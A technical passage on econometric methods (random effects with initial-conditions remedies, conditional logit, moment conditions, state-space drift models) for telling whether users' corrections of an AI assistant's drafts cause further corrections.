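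Opening a draft, scrolling through it and spending time on it are imperfect signs of reading. In *Edit Discovery in Human–AI Interactions*, Mirrokni, Kiyani and colleagues (2026) study how to choose which outputs to send to a reviewer, and distinguish confirmed outputs from skipped ones. They could count the needed edits their method missed only because they tested it on benchmarks with known answers. In a deployed system, nobody knows how many skipped outputs needed an edit, but a service can estimate the number by occasionally asking users to review a randomly chosen draft.

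### Records that start in the middle

Users have often made corrections before the record begins. The first recorded correction then reflects both the user's stable preferences and the effects of unrecorded earlier corrections. Econometricians call this the initial conditions problem.

Random-effects models assume that the personal constants follow a specified distribution, usually a normal one. They produce errors when they treat the first step of a record as unrelated to those constants. In population A, 80% of the users whose record opens with a correction are frequent correctors, compared with 20% of those whose record opens with an acceptance. A model that ignores this difference assumes the same share of frequent correctors in both groups, so it wrongly attributes some of the first group's later corrections to gamma.

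Arulampalam and Stewart (2008), in *Simplified Implementation of the Heckman Estimator of the Dynamic Probit Model*, simulated 200 people with four recorded steps each, after 25 unrecorded ones. The true history effect was 0.5 on the probit scale, but a model that did not account for the unrecorded steps gave an average estimate of 1.37.

Heckman proposed a remedy in another paper from 1981. It adds a separate equation for the first recorded step:

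first step: λ·z + θ·a + noise

later steps: γ·c(t−1) + b·x(t) + a + noise

1. Choose the variables z that could predict the first recorded response. They include the features of the first draft and, ideally, facts from before the record began, such as how long the user has had the assistant.
2. Let the same personal constant a appear in both equations. The factor θ allows it to matter more or less at the first step.
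3. For each possible value of a, calculate the probability of the user's whole sequence, including the first step.
4. Average these probabilities over the assumed distribution of a, and choose the parameters that make everyone's sequences most likely.

If θ is zero, the first step carries no information about the constant and the remedy is unnecessary. The remedy assumes that a simple equation can represent all the unrecorded history, and that the constants are normally distributed and unrelated to the task features. Analysts can relax the last assumption by adding each user's average task features to the equation for later steps.

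Wooldridge (2005), in *Simple solutions to the initial conditions problem*, takes the first response as given and doesn't try to explain it. Instead, he models what it reveals about the person:

a = k₀ + k₁·c(0) + k₂·x̄ + e

Here c(0) is the first recorded response, x̄ summarises the task features over the user's record, and e is what remains of the constant.

1. Substitute this expression for a in the equation for later steps.
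2. In practice, this means adding the user's first response and her summary x̄ to every later row of her data.
3. Drop the first step as an outcome and fit an ordinary random-effects model to the rest.
4. Read gamma from the coefficient on the previous response. The coefficient k₁ absorbs the link between the first response and the constant.

In population A, the average constant is 0.83 among users who start with a correction and −0.83 among the others, so k₁ should be about 1.66. Wooldridge's remedy needs no equation for the first step, but it assumes that e is normal with the same spread for everyone. This assumption is only approximate in population A, where the constant takes two values.

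In Arulampalam and Stewart's simulation, the remedies reduced the average error from 174% of the true effect to about 12% (Heckman) and 4% (Wooldridge). With five or more recorded steps, it was about 3% or less for both. The simulated constants were normally distributed, as both methods assume, which favors them. But the two remedies also gave similar estimates on real data about unemployment among British men. Ignoring the problem gave an estimate of 1.35 for the effect of last year's unemployment, compared with 0.79 using Heckman's remedy and 0.85 using Wooldridge's.

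In this standard form, neither remedy includes the drifting term u(t), so drift can still inflate gamma. Both also assume that the drafts don't depend on past corrections, so different estimators are needed if the assistant adapts to them.

The best solution is to log corrections from the user's first session. She has not yet corrected this learner at that point, so the working model can describe the first step without its history term, although habits she formed with another assistant may still carry over.

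### Mislabelled corrections

A few wrong labels can change the conclusions. Hyslop (1999) studied why married women who work in one year tend to work in the next. In his fullest model, the effect of working last year was 1.04, and lasting differences between women accounted for 49% of the unexplained variation. He found no clear evidence that these differences were related to the women's number of children or their husbands' earnings.

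Keane and Sauer fitted the same model to the same data, covering 1,812 women over seven years, but allowed for errors in the record of who worked. They estimated that only 1.3% to 1.8% of the entries were wrong. Yet in the fullest model, the effect of last year's work fell to about 0.73, the share attributed to lasting differences rose to 78%, and those differences were now clearly related to children and husbands' earnings.

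A single error can create two false changes. If a woman works every year and the record is wrong for one of them, she appears to stop and start again. Keane and Sauer inferred the error rate from the model rather than by checking individual answers, but their estimate is close to the rate from earlier repeat interviews in another survey.

Mislabelling can make a history effect look exactly like changing intent. Suppose users correct with probability 0.78125 after a correction and 0.21875 after an acceptance, so gamma is 2.55, and an automatic labeller gets a random 10% of steps wrong. Its labels then have the same statistical pattern as the corrections in population C, where gamma is zero. This is because the true corrections act as the moods do in C, and the labels act as C's corrections. However much data the analyst has, they can't tell the two cases apart unless they learn the labeller's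 error rate some other way.

Real labellers often do worse than that. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) used GPT-4o-mini, now an old model, to look for feedback in every user turn of a set of chats. Only 61% of the turns it flagged contained feedback, and it found only 36% of the turns that contained feedback. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) used the newer GPT-5.5 to sort edits to medical summaries. It agreed with experts 75% of the time on whether an edit changed clinical content, but only 52% of the time on whether an edit reflected personal preference. Each of these two percentages comes from about 25 edits, and the experts often disagreed with one another about personal preference, so not every disagreement is the labeller's error.

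Interpreting an edit is harder than detecting it. Jeong and colleagues estimate that over 45% of the edited notes in a sample from a commercial product contain an edit that the model's inputs don't support. A doctor may add a test result that the model never saw, which corrects the note but isn't evidence of how she likes notes written.

The service should keep the text before and after each edit, so that analysts can see exactly whether anything changed and relabel the edit later. People should check a random sample of the labels, including apparent acceptances. They should also check whether the error rate depends on the previous label, because errors can persist. In one of Keane and Sauer's models, the chance of wrongly recording a woman as working was 6% if she had previously been recorded as not working and 25% if she had been recorded as working.

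### People who stop correcting or leave

A user who stops correcting may be satisfied, tired or resigned to fixing things elsewhere. If she stops using the assistant, later averages no longer include her. Suppose half the frequent correctors in population A leave. The average correction rate falls from 50% to 40%, as if the assistant had improved, even though the remaining users correct as often as before.

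Users leaving a chat can also create what looks like a history effect. In one set of 74 chats that Liu and colleagues labelled by hand, 58% of users' second messages contained feedback, compared with 24 of the 25 messages from the fifth onwards. Giving feedback may lead to more feedback, but the increase could also come from users leaving, since only 17 of the chats reached a fourth message and people who got a good answer early had less reason to continue.

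Analysts can test how much people missing from a record could change a result. Baumann and colleagues studied developers who had to install a logging tool, a requirement that, according to *AgentLogs* (2026), biases the sample towards successful outcomes. The recorded sessions had an average success rating of 73.2 out of 100. Baumann and colleagues calculated that if unrecorded, abandoned sessions made up 20% of the total and each scored zero, the average would be 58.6.

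Unequal records also complicate Heckman's and Wooldridge's remedies. A first response recorded after two days of use is different evidence about a user from one recorded after two years, so its relationship to the personal constant should depend on when her record starts. The problem remains even if people join and leave at random.

### Checklist

For each step, log:

- the output shown and the information the learner had when producing it
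- the options open to the user and the effort each took
- the response, with separate codes for corrected, explicitly accepted, read without a response, unread and unknown
- the text before and after any edit, spoken or written instructions, and any automatic label with the labeller's version
- the time, and where each session starts and ends
- the learner's version, including its instructions and stored notes

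For each user, the record must include the date of first use, the number of tasks before the record began, and whether the record ended because she left, because she switched off logging, or because data collection stopped while she was still active.

The table gives the minimum number of consecutive steps per person, including the first recorded one. Reliable estimates also require data from many people, unless the method uses a long record from one person.

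| Method | Minimum steps per person |
|---|---|
| Checking whether the order of corrections matters | 3 |
| Random effects with Heckman's or Wooldridge's remedy | 3, but 5 or more for small errors in the simulations |
| Estimators that cancel out each user's constant | 4 in the simplest case |
| Models that track one person's changing intent | Often hundreds |
| Models of people who plan ahead | 2 if people have no hidden differences, usually at least 4 if they do |
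| Experiments that randomly prompt or prevent a correction | 2: the prompted step and the next one |

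## Removing stable differences between people

Even a complete log doesn't show how fussy each user is. To estimate gamma without knowing this, econometricians treat each user's fussiness as a constant and compare sequences chosen so that the constant cancels out. With short records, either ignoring the differences between users or estimating a separate constant for each of them can give badly wrong answers.

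### Why pooling overstates gamma

Pooling means treating every step in the log as if it came from the same person. The analyst compares steps that follow a correction with steps that follow an acceptance, but the two groups of steps come from different mixes of people. In population A, for example, frequent correctors supply most of the steps that follow a correction.

Suppose gamma is zero and each user corrects with her own fixed probability p. Pooling still produces a gap between the correction rate after a correction and the rate after an acceptance:

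gap = variance of p across users / (mean of p × (1 − mean of p))

In population A this is 0.09 / 0.25 = 0.36, the difference between 0.68 and 0.32. A variance can't be negative, so the error is always upward. The error is small when users are similar. If half of them correct 60% of drafts and half correct 40%, the two rates are 0.52 and 0.48, and the spurious gamma is 0.16.

Adding known facts about the users may not help much. In the soft-drink study, Dano and colleagues' pooled estimate for cola was inflated even though they had adjusted it for each household's size, income and race.

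### Why one constant per user is also biased

The natural remedy is to give each user her own constant and estimate all the constants together with gamma. Econometricians call an unrestricted personal constant a fixed effect. The usual estimation method is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the recorded sequences most probable.

Estimating a separate constant for each user works when each record is long, but it fails with four steps per user. The model takes the first response as given, so three responses remain to fit. If a user corrected one of those three drafts, her estimated constant has to fit an average of one in three. If that only correction came early, all her later responses were acceptances. Compared with her own average, corrections therefore seem to discourage further corrections, and the estimate of gamma is too low.

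Adding users doesn't help, because each new user has their own constant, which must be estimated from only three responses. This is known as the incidental parameters problem, which Neyman and Scott described in 1948.

The bias can be large enough to reverse the conclusion. With four-step records from an unlimited number of users, the method estimates gamma at about −2.4 for population A, where the true value is zero, and at −0.75 for population B, where the true value is 1.51. In both cases, an analyst would wrongly conclude that correcting one draft makes users less likely to correct the next.

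### Cancelling the constant

Write 1 for a correction and 0 for an acceptance, so that 1100 means two corrections followed by two acceptances. Ignore the task features for now, and take the first entry as given. In the working model, a user with constant a then produces the rest of 1100 and 1010 with these probabilities:

1100: e^(a+γ)/(1 + e^(a+γ)) × 1/(1 + e^(a+γ)) × 1/(1 + e^a)

1010: 1/(1 + e^(a+γ)) × e^a/(1 + e^a) × 1/(1 + e^(a+γ))

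Both lines have the same denominators in a different order, so dividing the first line by the second leaves e^(a+γ)/e^a = e^γ, and the constant a cancels. The odds of producing 1100 rather than 1010 are therefore e^γ both for a user who corrects nearly everything and for one who corrects almost nothing.

The same is true of 0011 and 0101. In each pair, both sequences contain two corrections and have the same first and last entries. They differ only in whether one correction directly follows another, which is the pattern that gamma affects.

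To estimate gamma:

1. Keep the users whose four steps are 1100, 0011, 1010 or 0101.
2. Count those with 1100 or 0011, where the corrections are together.
3. Count those with 1010 or 0101, where they are apart.
4. Divide the first count by the second and take the natural logarithm.

Suppose 180 users have their corrections together and 120 have them apart. Gamma is then ln(180/120) = ln 1.5 = 0.41. Its standard error is √(1/180 + 1/120) = 0.12, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.17 to 0.64. Correcting one draft multiplies the odds of correcting the next by about 1.5.

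Econometricians call this conditional logit because it conditions on the first entry, the last entry and the total number of corrections. Conditioning on the first entry also avoids the initial conditions problem, so it doesn't need Heckman's or Wooldridge's remedy.

The other twelve sequences don't contribute. For example, a user who corrects all four drafts can produce only one sequence. The sequences 0100 and 0010 are equally likely whatever gamma is, and so are 1101 and 1011.

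Three steps are not quite enough to determine γ. The odds of 110 against 101 lie between 1 and e^γ, depending on the user's constant, so three-step records give the sign of γ and a minimum for its size. Honoré and Weidner (2021) prove in *Moment Conditions for Dynamic Panel Logit Models with Fixed Effects* that no weighting of three-step sequences removes the constant unless γ is zero.

Longer records allow more comparisons. Among sequences with the same first entry, last entry and number of corrections, the probability of each order is proportional to e^(γ×j), where j counts how often one correction directly follows another. For example, 111000 is e^(2γ) times as likely as 101010.

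### What happens in the three populations

The table shows what an analyst would expect to find with four-step records from 10,000 users in each population.

| | A: stable differences | B: history effect | C: changing intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| True gamma | 0 | 1.51 | 0 |
| Pooled estimate | 1.51 | 1.51 | 1.51 |
| One constant per user | −2.4 | −0.75 | −1.1 |
| Users with 1100 or 0011 | 512 | 1,480 | 1,213 |
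| Users with 1010 or 0101 | 512 | 328 | 426 |
| Conditional logit estimate | 0 | 1.51 | 1.05 |

Conditional logit gives the right answer for A and B, but not for C. Users in C have moods that change regardless of what they do, and a mood that changes partway through a record also clusters corrections. The estimate of 1.05 has a standard error of about 0.06, so it would look like overwhelming evidence of a history effect that doesn't exist.

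The estimate for C is below 1.51 only because the records are short. A mood in C lasts 4.6 steps on average, so over four steps it often looks like a stable trait, and part of it cancels along with the constant. Less of it cancels in longer records, so collecting them makes this particular error worse.

The method also discards most users, keeping about 10% in A, 18% in B and 16% in C. All users in B have the same constant, so pooling is valid there, and conditional logit needs about six times as many users to reach the same precision as pooling.

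### Converting gamma into a change in probability

The designer of an assistant can't predict the number of extra corrections from a gamma of 0.41 alone, because that number also depends on the users' constants, which conditional logit cancels out. Econometricians long considered this a basic weakness of fixed-effects methods.

Aguirregabiria and Carro (2021), in *Identification of Average Marginal Effects in Fixed Effects Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, showed that it isn't. Four steps are enough to determine the average change in probability, even though they don't reveal how the constants are distributed. Without task features, the calculation is short:

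average effect = (e^γ − 1) × (share of users with 010 + share with 101)

The shares refer to any three consecutive steps. The formula works because the effect on a single user equals (e^γ − 1) times the probability that she corrects after an acceptance times the probability that she accepts after a correction. The product of those two probabilities is also her chance of producing 010 or 101, so the analyst can read its average directly from the log.

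In population B, 10.24% of users produce one of those two sequences, and e^γ − 1 is 3.516. The average effect is their product, 0.36, which matches the rise from 0.32 to 0.68. In the example with a gamma of 0.41, if 12% of users produced 010 or 101, one correction would raise the chance of another by 0.5 × 0.12, or six percentage points.

### When the drafts differ

Real drafts vary in length, difficulty and audience. Once the model includes the task features x(t), the denominators for 1100 and 1010 no longer match automatically. With the steps numbered from 0 to 3, the draft at step 2 in 1100 follows a correction and the draft at step 3 follows an acceptance, while in 1010 the order is reversed. The denominators cancel only if those two drafts have the same features.

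Honoré and Kyriazidou (2000), in *Panel Data Discrete Choice Models with Lagged Dependent Variables*, built an estimator on this condition. It uses users for whom x(2) = x(3). For them:

log-odds of 1100 against 1010 = γ + b·(x(1) − x(2))

log-odds of 0011 against 0101 = γ − b·(x(1) − x(2))

If the odds are 2 to 1 in the first comparison and even in the second, the two log-odds are 0.69 and 0. Their average, 0.35, is gamma. Half their difference, also 0.35, is the effect of the change in the draft between steps 1 and 2.

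Exact matches are rare for features such as word count, so the estimator gives more weight to users whose drafts nearly match. As a result, halving its error takes more than four times as many users, compared with four times as many for an ordinary estimate. Each additional feature makes matches harder to find, and a feature that changes at every step by definition, such as the number of drafts so far, never matches.

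Honoré and Weidner removed the need for matching. They looked for a set of weights, one for each possible sequence, whose average across users is zero at the true values of gamma and b, whatever the users' constants are. An equation of this kind is called a moment condition. One of theirs applies to users who accepted the first draft:

| Sequence | Weight |
|---|---|
| 0010 | e^(b·(x(1) − x(2))) |
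| 0011 | e^(b·(x(1) − x(3)) − γ) |
| 0100 or 0101 | −1 |
| 0110 | e^(b·(x(3) − x(2))) − 1 |
| 0000, 0001 or 0111 | 0 |

If all the drafts are alike, the condition reduces to the earlier result. The sequences 0010 and 0100 are equally probable, and the probability of 0011 divided by e^γ equals the probability of 0101.

To find the weights, Honoré and Weidner first considered extreme users. A user with a very large positive constant corrects every draft after the first, and one with a very large negative constant accepts them all, so 0111 and 0000 must have zero weight. They found the remaining weights by solving a set of linear equations. There are two moment conditions for each possible first response. The analyst then uses the generalised method of moments, which chooses the values of gamma and b that bring the averages closest to zero.

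The conditions use drafts that don't match, and the estimates improve at the ordinary rate but still depend on users whose behaviour varied. In one of Honoré and Weidner's simulations, about half the people contributed nothing to the estimates.

The approach also extends to longer memories. If a user's response depends on her last two responses, six recorded steps are enough to estimate both effects with features in the model, and five are enough without them. Records can have gaps, as long as the gaps don't depend on the user's responses after accounting for the features and her constant. This condition fails if a user abandons the assistant because she is fed up with correcting it.

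### Youth employment

Dobronyi, Gu and colleagues compared these methods on real data in *Identification of Dynamic Panel Logit Models with Fixed Effects* (2021). They followed 5,097 young Americans from 2007 to 2010 and counted someone as employed in any year they worked more than 1,000 hours. Gamma here is the effect of being employed in the previous year. All the estimates in the table allow for the spouse's income.

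| Method | Estimated gamma | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 3.11 | 3.02 to 3.20 |
| One constant per person | −0.68 | −0.85 to −0.51 |
| Moment conditions of Honoré and Weidner | 1.89 | 1.51 to 2.73 |
| Method of Dobronyi and colleagues | 1.44 | 0.86 to 2.43 |

Both biases appear. Pooling gives an estimate roughly double those from methods that cancel the constants. In terms of odds, it implies that being employed one year multiplies the odds of being employed the next by 22, while the better estimates suggest a factor between 4 and 7. Giving each person a constant produces a negative effect, as it did in population B, and the narrow confidence interval makes this wrong estimate look precise.

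Dobronyi and colleagues' method summarises the unknown distribution of constants by a few of its averages, and requires those averages to be ones that some real distribution could have. This requirement lets the method report a range for gamma when the data can't determine a single value. When they added a time trend shared by everyone, for example, the estimate became a range from 1.21 to 1.43. A shared trend is a very limited form of changing intent, because it doesn't cover people whose circumstances change at different times and in different directions, as the moods do in population C.

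### More than two responses

If an analyst distinguishes small edits from complete rewrites, each user has a separate constant for each possible response, and all of these constants have to cancel.

The same kind of comparison still works in the simplest case. Suppose users can accept a draft, edit it or rewrite it, and each kind of correction affects only the chance of making the same kind again. The sequences edit, edit, rewrite, accept and edit, rewrite, edit, accept contain the same responses, and both have two steps that follow an edit and one that follows a rewrite. The odds of the first sequence against the second are e^γ, where γ is here the effect of one edit on the next.

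In an October 2026 paper, Dano and colleagues extend the moment conditions to this setting, so the options can also have features that vary, such as prices. They compare the real model with an artificial one that generates the same responses in a different order. A household's tastes contribute the same total in any order, so they cancel in the ratio of the two models' probabilities. As with two options, the method requires at least four recorded choices.

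Their soft-drink data had five categories, and 59% of purchases repeated the previous category. Pooled estimates of gamma ranged from 1.5 to 2.5 across the categories. With tastes cancelled, they ranged from 0.02 for citrus drinks to 0.29 for drinks with unusual flavours. The estimates for citrus drinks and the "other" category were within about one standard error of zero, while the remaining three were a little more than two standard errors above it. The estimated effect of price was about −0.11 in every version.

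The number of possible moment conditions grows quickly as options and recorded choices are added. With four options and six recorded choices, there are 524 for each first choice. Dano and colleagues used 85 in total. Each condition also leaves most of the data unused. Between 71% and 91% of the stretches of purchases they examined contributed nothing to the condition for a given category.

A multinomial logit model also assumes that the relative odds of two options don't depend on which other options are available, which may not hold for corrections. For example, a new "shorten" button will probably replace many manual cuts but few complaints about wrong facts.

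### When the learner adapts

All the methods above that include task features assume strict exogeneity, which means that later inputs don't respond to the person's earlier choices. This is plausible for the soft drink purchases that Dano and colleagues studied, because they used average prices across all the stores in a large market area, and one household's choice of cola barely affects those. It is much less plausible for an AI assistant, which is meant to change its drafts in response to corrections.

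An example shows what can go wrong. Suppose the true gamma is zero and a long draft adds 1 to the log-odds of a correction. After a long draft, the assistant writes a short one with probability 0.9 if the user corrected the long one and 0.1 if she accepted it. After a short draft, the assistant writes another short one with probability 0.9, whether she corrected or accepted the first.

The analyst selects users who received a long draft at step 1 and short drafts at steps 2 and 3, so the last two drafts match as Honoré and Kyriazidou's estimator requires. But a short draft at step 2 usually results from a correction at step 1, so the selected group contains too many users who corrected the long draft. The formulas therefore give a length effect of 3.2 instead of 1. The estimate of gamma is still zero in this example because the assistant responds to everyone in the same way. If the assistant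 adapts more to some users than to others, the estimate of gamma can be wrong too.

*Sufficient Statistics for Markovian Feedback Process and Unobserved Heterogeneity* (Shin, 2026) studies this problem for features with a limited number of values, such as short and long. The next draft may depend on the current draft and the user's response to it, in a way that may differ between users. Shin compares only sequences in which each combination of draft, response and next draft occurs the same number of times, which cancels both the assistant's behaviour and the user's constant.

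With four steps, this can be as simple as comparing 0011 with 0101 among users whose last three drafts were all long. Shin proves that four steps are enough to determine gamma in this way. Gamma measures the effect of one correction on the next with the draft held fixed, so it excludes any history effect that occurs through changes in the learner.

The effect of length, b, is harder to recover. Once the combinations match, every sequence in the comparison contains the same number of corrected long drafts, so b drops out, however long the records are. For a simpler model without a history effect, Shin also proves that no other method could recover b from the probabilities of the recorded sequences, whatever their length.

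Either of two further assumptions makes it possible to estimate b. One is that the next draft depends only on the user's latest response, not on the previous draft. This might hold for an assistant that follows a simple rule, such as writing a short email after every cut. The other is that the first recorded draft and response are unrelated to the user's constant and to how the assistant adapts to her. This is hard to defend, because users who correct often are more likely to correct the first recorded draft too.

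Even Shin's result for gamma may not apply to many current assistants. It requires the next draft to depend only on the current draft and response, and in the same way throughout the record. If an assistant stores notes from every correction, its next draft also depends on earlier corrections, and a model update changes how drafts depend on what came before. Where possible, it is simpler to estimate gamma from a period when the assistant was not adapting.

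### Fixed effects or random effects

The random-effects models described earlier assume a distribution for the constants instead of cancelling them. Aguirregabiria and Carro note that short records can't establish the true shape of that distribution, and that the estimates may be wrong if the assumed shape is wrong. Conditional logit doesn't assume a distribution, so it works without adjustment in population A, where the constants are far from normal.

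Unlike conditional logit, random effects models use every record, including those of users who always or never correct, so they are more precise if the assumed distribution is about right. They can also estimate a particular user's stable preference by combining her record with what the model implies about users in general. A learner needs that estimate to set the length of the next email, and conditional logit can't provide it because it cancels that preference out of the model.

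An analyst can therefore use conditional logit or the moment conditions to estimate gamma, and random effects to estimate what individual users want. Estimating gamma with random effects as well provides a check. If the two estimates of gamma differ by more than chance would explain, the assumed distribution of constants may be wrong. Even if they agree, the result could still be due to changing intent.

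## Telling changing intent from a reaction to earlier corrections

Conditional logit estimated gamma at 1.05 for population C, where the true value is zero, because the method cancels out constants but not a mood that lasts for several drafts and then changes. To tell C from population B, where corrections do lead to more corrections, the analyst needs something that affected an earlier correction but not the user's mood. A fault in the earlier draft can serve this purpose.

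### The lagged-input test

Suppose yesterday's draft called the client by the wrong name and every user corrected it, while today's draft is ordinary. In population B, users correct today's draft with probability 0.68 because they have all just made a correction. In population C, the probability is 0.50, the same as it would have been without yesterday's error, because the wrong name didn't affect anyone's mood. A correction in C is usually a sign of a fussy mood, but yesterday's wasn't, because easygoing users made it too.

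The econometrician Gary Chamberlain proposed a test based on this idea. It leaves the previous correction out of the model and puts the previous draft in its place:

log-odds of correcting at step t = a + b·x(t) + d·x(t−1)

If one correction has no effect on the next, d is zero.

The test also works with smaller differences. Suppose users correct 60% of long drafts and 40% of short ones, and yesterday's draft length was random. In population B, the probability of correcting an ordinary draft today is then 0.6 × 0.68 + 0.4 × 0.32 = 0.536 after a long draft and 0.464 after a short one. In C, it is 0.50 after both. The analyst can also recover the size of the effect in B by dividing the difference in today's correction rate, 0.072, by the difference in yesterday's, 0.20. The result, 0.36, is the true rise from 0.32 without a correction yesterday to 0.68 with one.

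All this assumes that yesterday's draft affects today's response only through yesterday's correction. A contrast effect like the one with the circles would violate that assumption, and a contrast effect of seven percentage points would hide the whole history effect in B. The bias can also go the other way. A user who sees the wrong name in one email may read the next more suspiciously, even if she left the mistake for a colleague to fix.

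The length of yesterday's draft must also be unrelated to what the user wanted at the time. This condition fails if the assistant adapts to corrections. In population C, frequent corrections are a sign of a fussy mood, so if the assistant shortens its drafts after corrections, a short draft yesterday is also a sign of one. The analyst would find that more corrections follow short drafts and report a negative history effect, even though corrections have no effect. The best variation in draft length comes from events the user didn't influence, such as an outage that switched everyone to an older model for a day. A service can also create this variation by randomising drafts in an experiment.

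Two further problems are easier to fix. Consecutive drafts tend to resemble each other, so if the log describes today's draft poorly, yesterday's draft may predict today's correction only because of that resemblance. Some users also always get longer drafts than others and may differ in fussiness. Adding each user's average draft length to the model helps with this second problem.

The last difficulty is sample size. Even with the very large history effect in the example, the difference between 0.536 and 0.464 reaches two standard errors only with about 770 independent pairs of drafts. If one correction raised the chance of the next by six percentage points, the same test would need about 28,000 pairs. When the test finds nothing, the analyst should therefore check how much the earlier drafts changed the earlier corrections. If that change was very small, d will be close to zero whatever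 gamma is.

Much of the experience with this test comes from shopping data. Erdem and Sun (2001), in *Testing for Choice Dynamics in Panel Data*, applied Chamberlain's method to brand choices, where the lagged inputs are variables such as last week's prices. If a discount persuaded a household to try a brand last week, it should raise the household's chance of buying that brand this week only if the purchase itself affects later choices. But a discount can also lead people to stock up, and then last week's price affects this week's choice directly. Erdem and Sun also fitted a model with both past purchases and past inputs to separate their effects.

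Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2010), in *State dependence and alternative explanations for consumer inertia*, concluded that households' tendency to rebuy the same packaged goods is not due to tastes changing over time, and that it remains after flexibly controlling for lasting differences in taste. So history effects in shopping are real, although Dano and colleagues' estimates for soft drinks suggest that they can be small.

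### Comparing the past with the future

Perception researchers face the same problem when a person or animal makes hundreds of similar judgments in a row, such as whether more clicks came from the left or the right. They call the threshold between the two answers the decision criterion. Like a user's fussiness, it can drift for reasons unrelated to earlier choices or shift in response to them.

In 2020, Lak and colleagues and Mendonça and colleagues proposed a convenient way to remove the drift. A choice can't be influenced by one that comes after it. If it is nevertheless associated with the next choice, something that lasted for both must be responsible. Slow drift should produce about the same association in both directions, so they subtracted one from the other. For corrections, the formula would be:

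history effect = [P(c(t)=1 | c(t−1)=1) − P(c(t)=1 | c(t−1)=0)] − [P(c(t)=1 | c(t+1)=1) − P(c(t)=1 | c(t+1)=0)]

The first bracket is the association with the past, and the second is the association with the future. In population C, both are 0.36, and subtracting gives the correct answer of zero.

The answer is also zero in population B, but there it is wrong. A user who switches from accepting to correcting must switch back before doing so again, so over a long record the two kinds of switch are equally common. One-step tables therefore look the same whether the analyst reads the record forwards or backwards. Users in B corrected 68% of the drafts that came just before a correction and 68% of those that came just after one. The same happens in any yes-or-no record with a steady overall correction rate, so this version of the subtraction can't detect a history effect in such a record.

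Perception researchers have slightly more information, because they compute the difference separately after rewarded and unrewarded choices. In *Limitations of a proposed correction for slow drifts in decision criterion*, Gupta and Brody (2022) tested that version on simulated left-right choices. They first simulated an observer with a drifting criterion and no history effect. The observer seemed to repeat its choices, especially after errors, because errors were most common when the criterion had drifted far to one side. The subtraction removed this false effect, as intended.

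Then they added real history effects. The rules for these effects are usually named for what the observer does after a reward ("win") or an error ("lose"). For example, "win-stay, lose-switch" means repeating a rewarded choice and abandoning an unrewarded one.

| True rule | Result of the subtraction |
|---|---|
| Win-stay, lose-switch | Approximately correct |
| Win-stay, no reaction to errors | Win-stay, lose-switch |
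| Stay after both | Win-stay, lose-switch |
| Switch after both | Win-switch, lose-stay |

These failures occurred even when there was no drift to remove. The observer in the second row ignores errors and has no tendency to stay or switch after one, so the association with the past is zero. But the choice before an error was usually rewarded, and the observer tended to repeat it, so the error trial resembles the trial before it. Subtracting this resemblance from zero, as if it were drift, produces a false tendency to switch.

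This casts doubt on at least one published conclusion. The International Brain Laboratory reported that the raw choices in its dataset looked like win-stay, lose-stay, but that the subtraction revealed win-stay, lose-switch. According to Gupta and Brody's simulations, a true win-stay, lose-stay rule would have given the same result. In their data from 19 rats, the rats differed considerably in how they reacted to wins and errors, but after the subtraction they all appeared to follow nearly the same win-stay, lose-switch rule.

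The lagged-input test is valid only if the analyst includes the users who accepted the earlier draft as well as those who corrected it. In the simulations with drift alone, the difficulty of the previous stimulus had no effect on the observer's choice, but it seemed to have one among trials that followed a correct answer. This happened because an observer who gets a hard stimulus right probably had a criterion that happened to favour the right answer. The same error can occur in population C if the analyst keeps only the users who corrected yesterday's draft. Suppose that draft was so good that users in an easygoing mood almost never corrected it and users in a fussy mood did so half the time. Nearly all the users who corrected it were in a fussy mood, and they correct today with probability 0.71. If the draft had instead contained the wrong name for the client, the probability would be 0.50.

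### Estimating drift and history effects together

The alternative to subtracting drift is to describe it explicitly. A state-space model has an unobserved quantity that changes over time, and observed responses that depend on it. Adding an equation for the drifting term turns the working model into one:

log-odds of correcting at step t = b·x(t) + γ·c(t−1) + u(t)

u(t) = μ + ρ·(u(t−1) − μ) + noise

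Here u(t) includes both the user's constant and her drift. Its long-run average μ is her stable preference, and γ is the history effect as before. The number ρ, between 0 and 1, determines how long a departure from the average lasts. If ρ is 0.9, nine-tenths of a departure remains at the next step. The noise variance σ² determines how large the departures are.

The analyst can separate γ from u(t) partly because of the same variation that the lagged-input test relies on. When a user corrects a terrible draft, the draft's quality explains the correction, so the model's estimate of her mood hardly changes. If she is then more likely to correct the next draft, γ has to account for the increase. An adapting assistant causes fewer problems here than in the lagged-input test, as long as the log starts with the first session and contains everything the assistant responded to. The assistant's behaviour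 then provides no information about the user's mood beyond what is in her recorded responses.

When the drafts are all alike, the order of the responses is the only evidence left, and it differs only slightly between populations B and C. Even an analyst who had exact descriptions of both populations, and only had to decide which one produced a record, would need about 800 steps for the evidence to favour the right one by 20 to 1 on average. A hundred identical users with ten steps each would provide about as much evidence.

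Gupta and Brody fitted a model of this kind with two history terms, one for rewarded and one for unrewarded choices. The criterion in their fitted model follows a random walk, which corresponds to ρ = 1. The fitting procedure alternates between two tasks:

1. Given a guess at the parameters, find the path of the criterion that best explains the choices, and how uncertain that path is.
2. Given that path and its uncertainty, find the parameters that make the choices most likely.
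3. Repeat until the answers stop changing.

In a simulation with 40,000 trials and a win-stay, lose-stay rule, the model recovered the path of the drift and the rule that the subtraction had got wrong. Its estimates were still reasonably precise with 1,000 trials. They became biased and erratic only when the criterion's changes from one trial to the next were larger than the noise in the observer's perception, and even then the direction of the history effect was correct.

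The model preserved the differences between the 19 rats, which averaged about 50,000 trials each. It also estimated a stronger tendency to switch after errors than the raw choices showed, because drift makes an animal look more repetitive than its rule alone would. Nobody knows the rats' true rules, so the evidence that the model recovers them correctly comes from simulations, and Gupta and Brody generated the simulated choices with almost exactly the model they then fitted.

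### Drift in human judgments

Because few people will complete 50,000 trials, Vloeberghs, Urai and colleagues (2025) developed a version for shorter human records in *A Bayesian hierarchical model of trial-to-trial fluctuations in decision criterion*. They first simulated groups of 50 people with 5,000 trials each, whose criterion drifted but whose previous response had no effect on the next. A model with a fixed criterion falsely estimated a tendency to repeat responses, and this false tendency grew as the drift became stronger and longer-lasting. The model also underestimated the effect of the stimulus. Similarly, ignoring drift in corrections can lead a model to overestimate a user's tendency to repeat her last response and underestimate the effect of the draft.

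Their own model uses the two equations above and estimates ρ separately for each person. To compensate for short records, it assumes that people's parameters come from common distributions, which are normal for the stable averages and for the effects of the stimulus and the previous response. The estimates for someone with a few hundred trials therefore also use everyone else's data. This is the random-effects approach, and its usual weakness is that the assumed distribution may be wrong.

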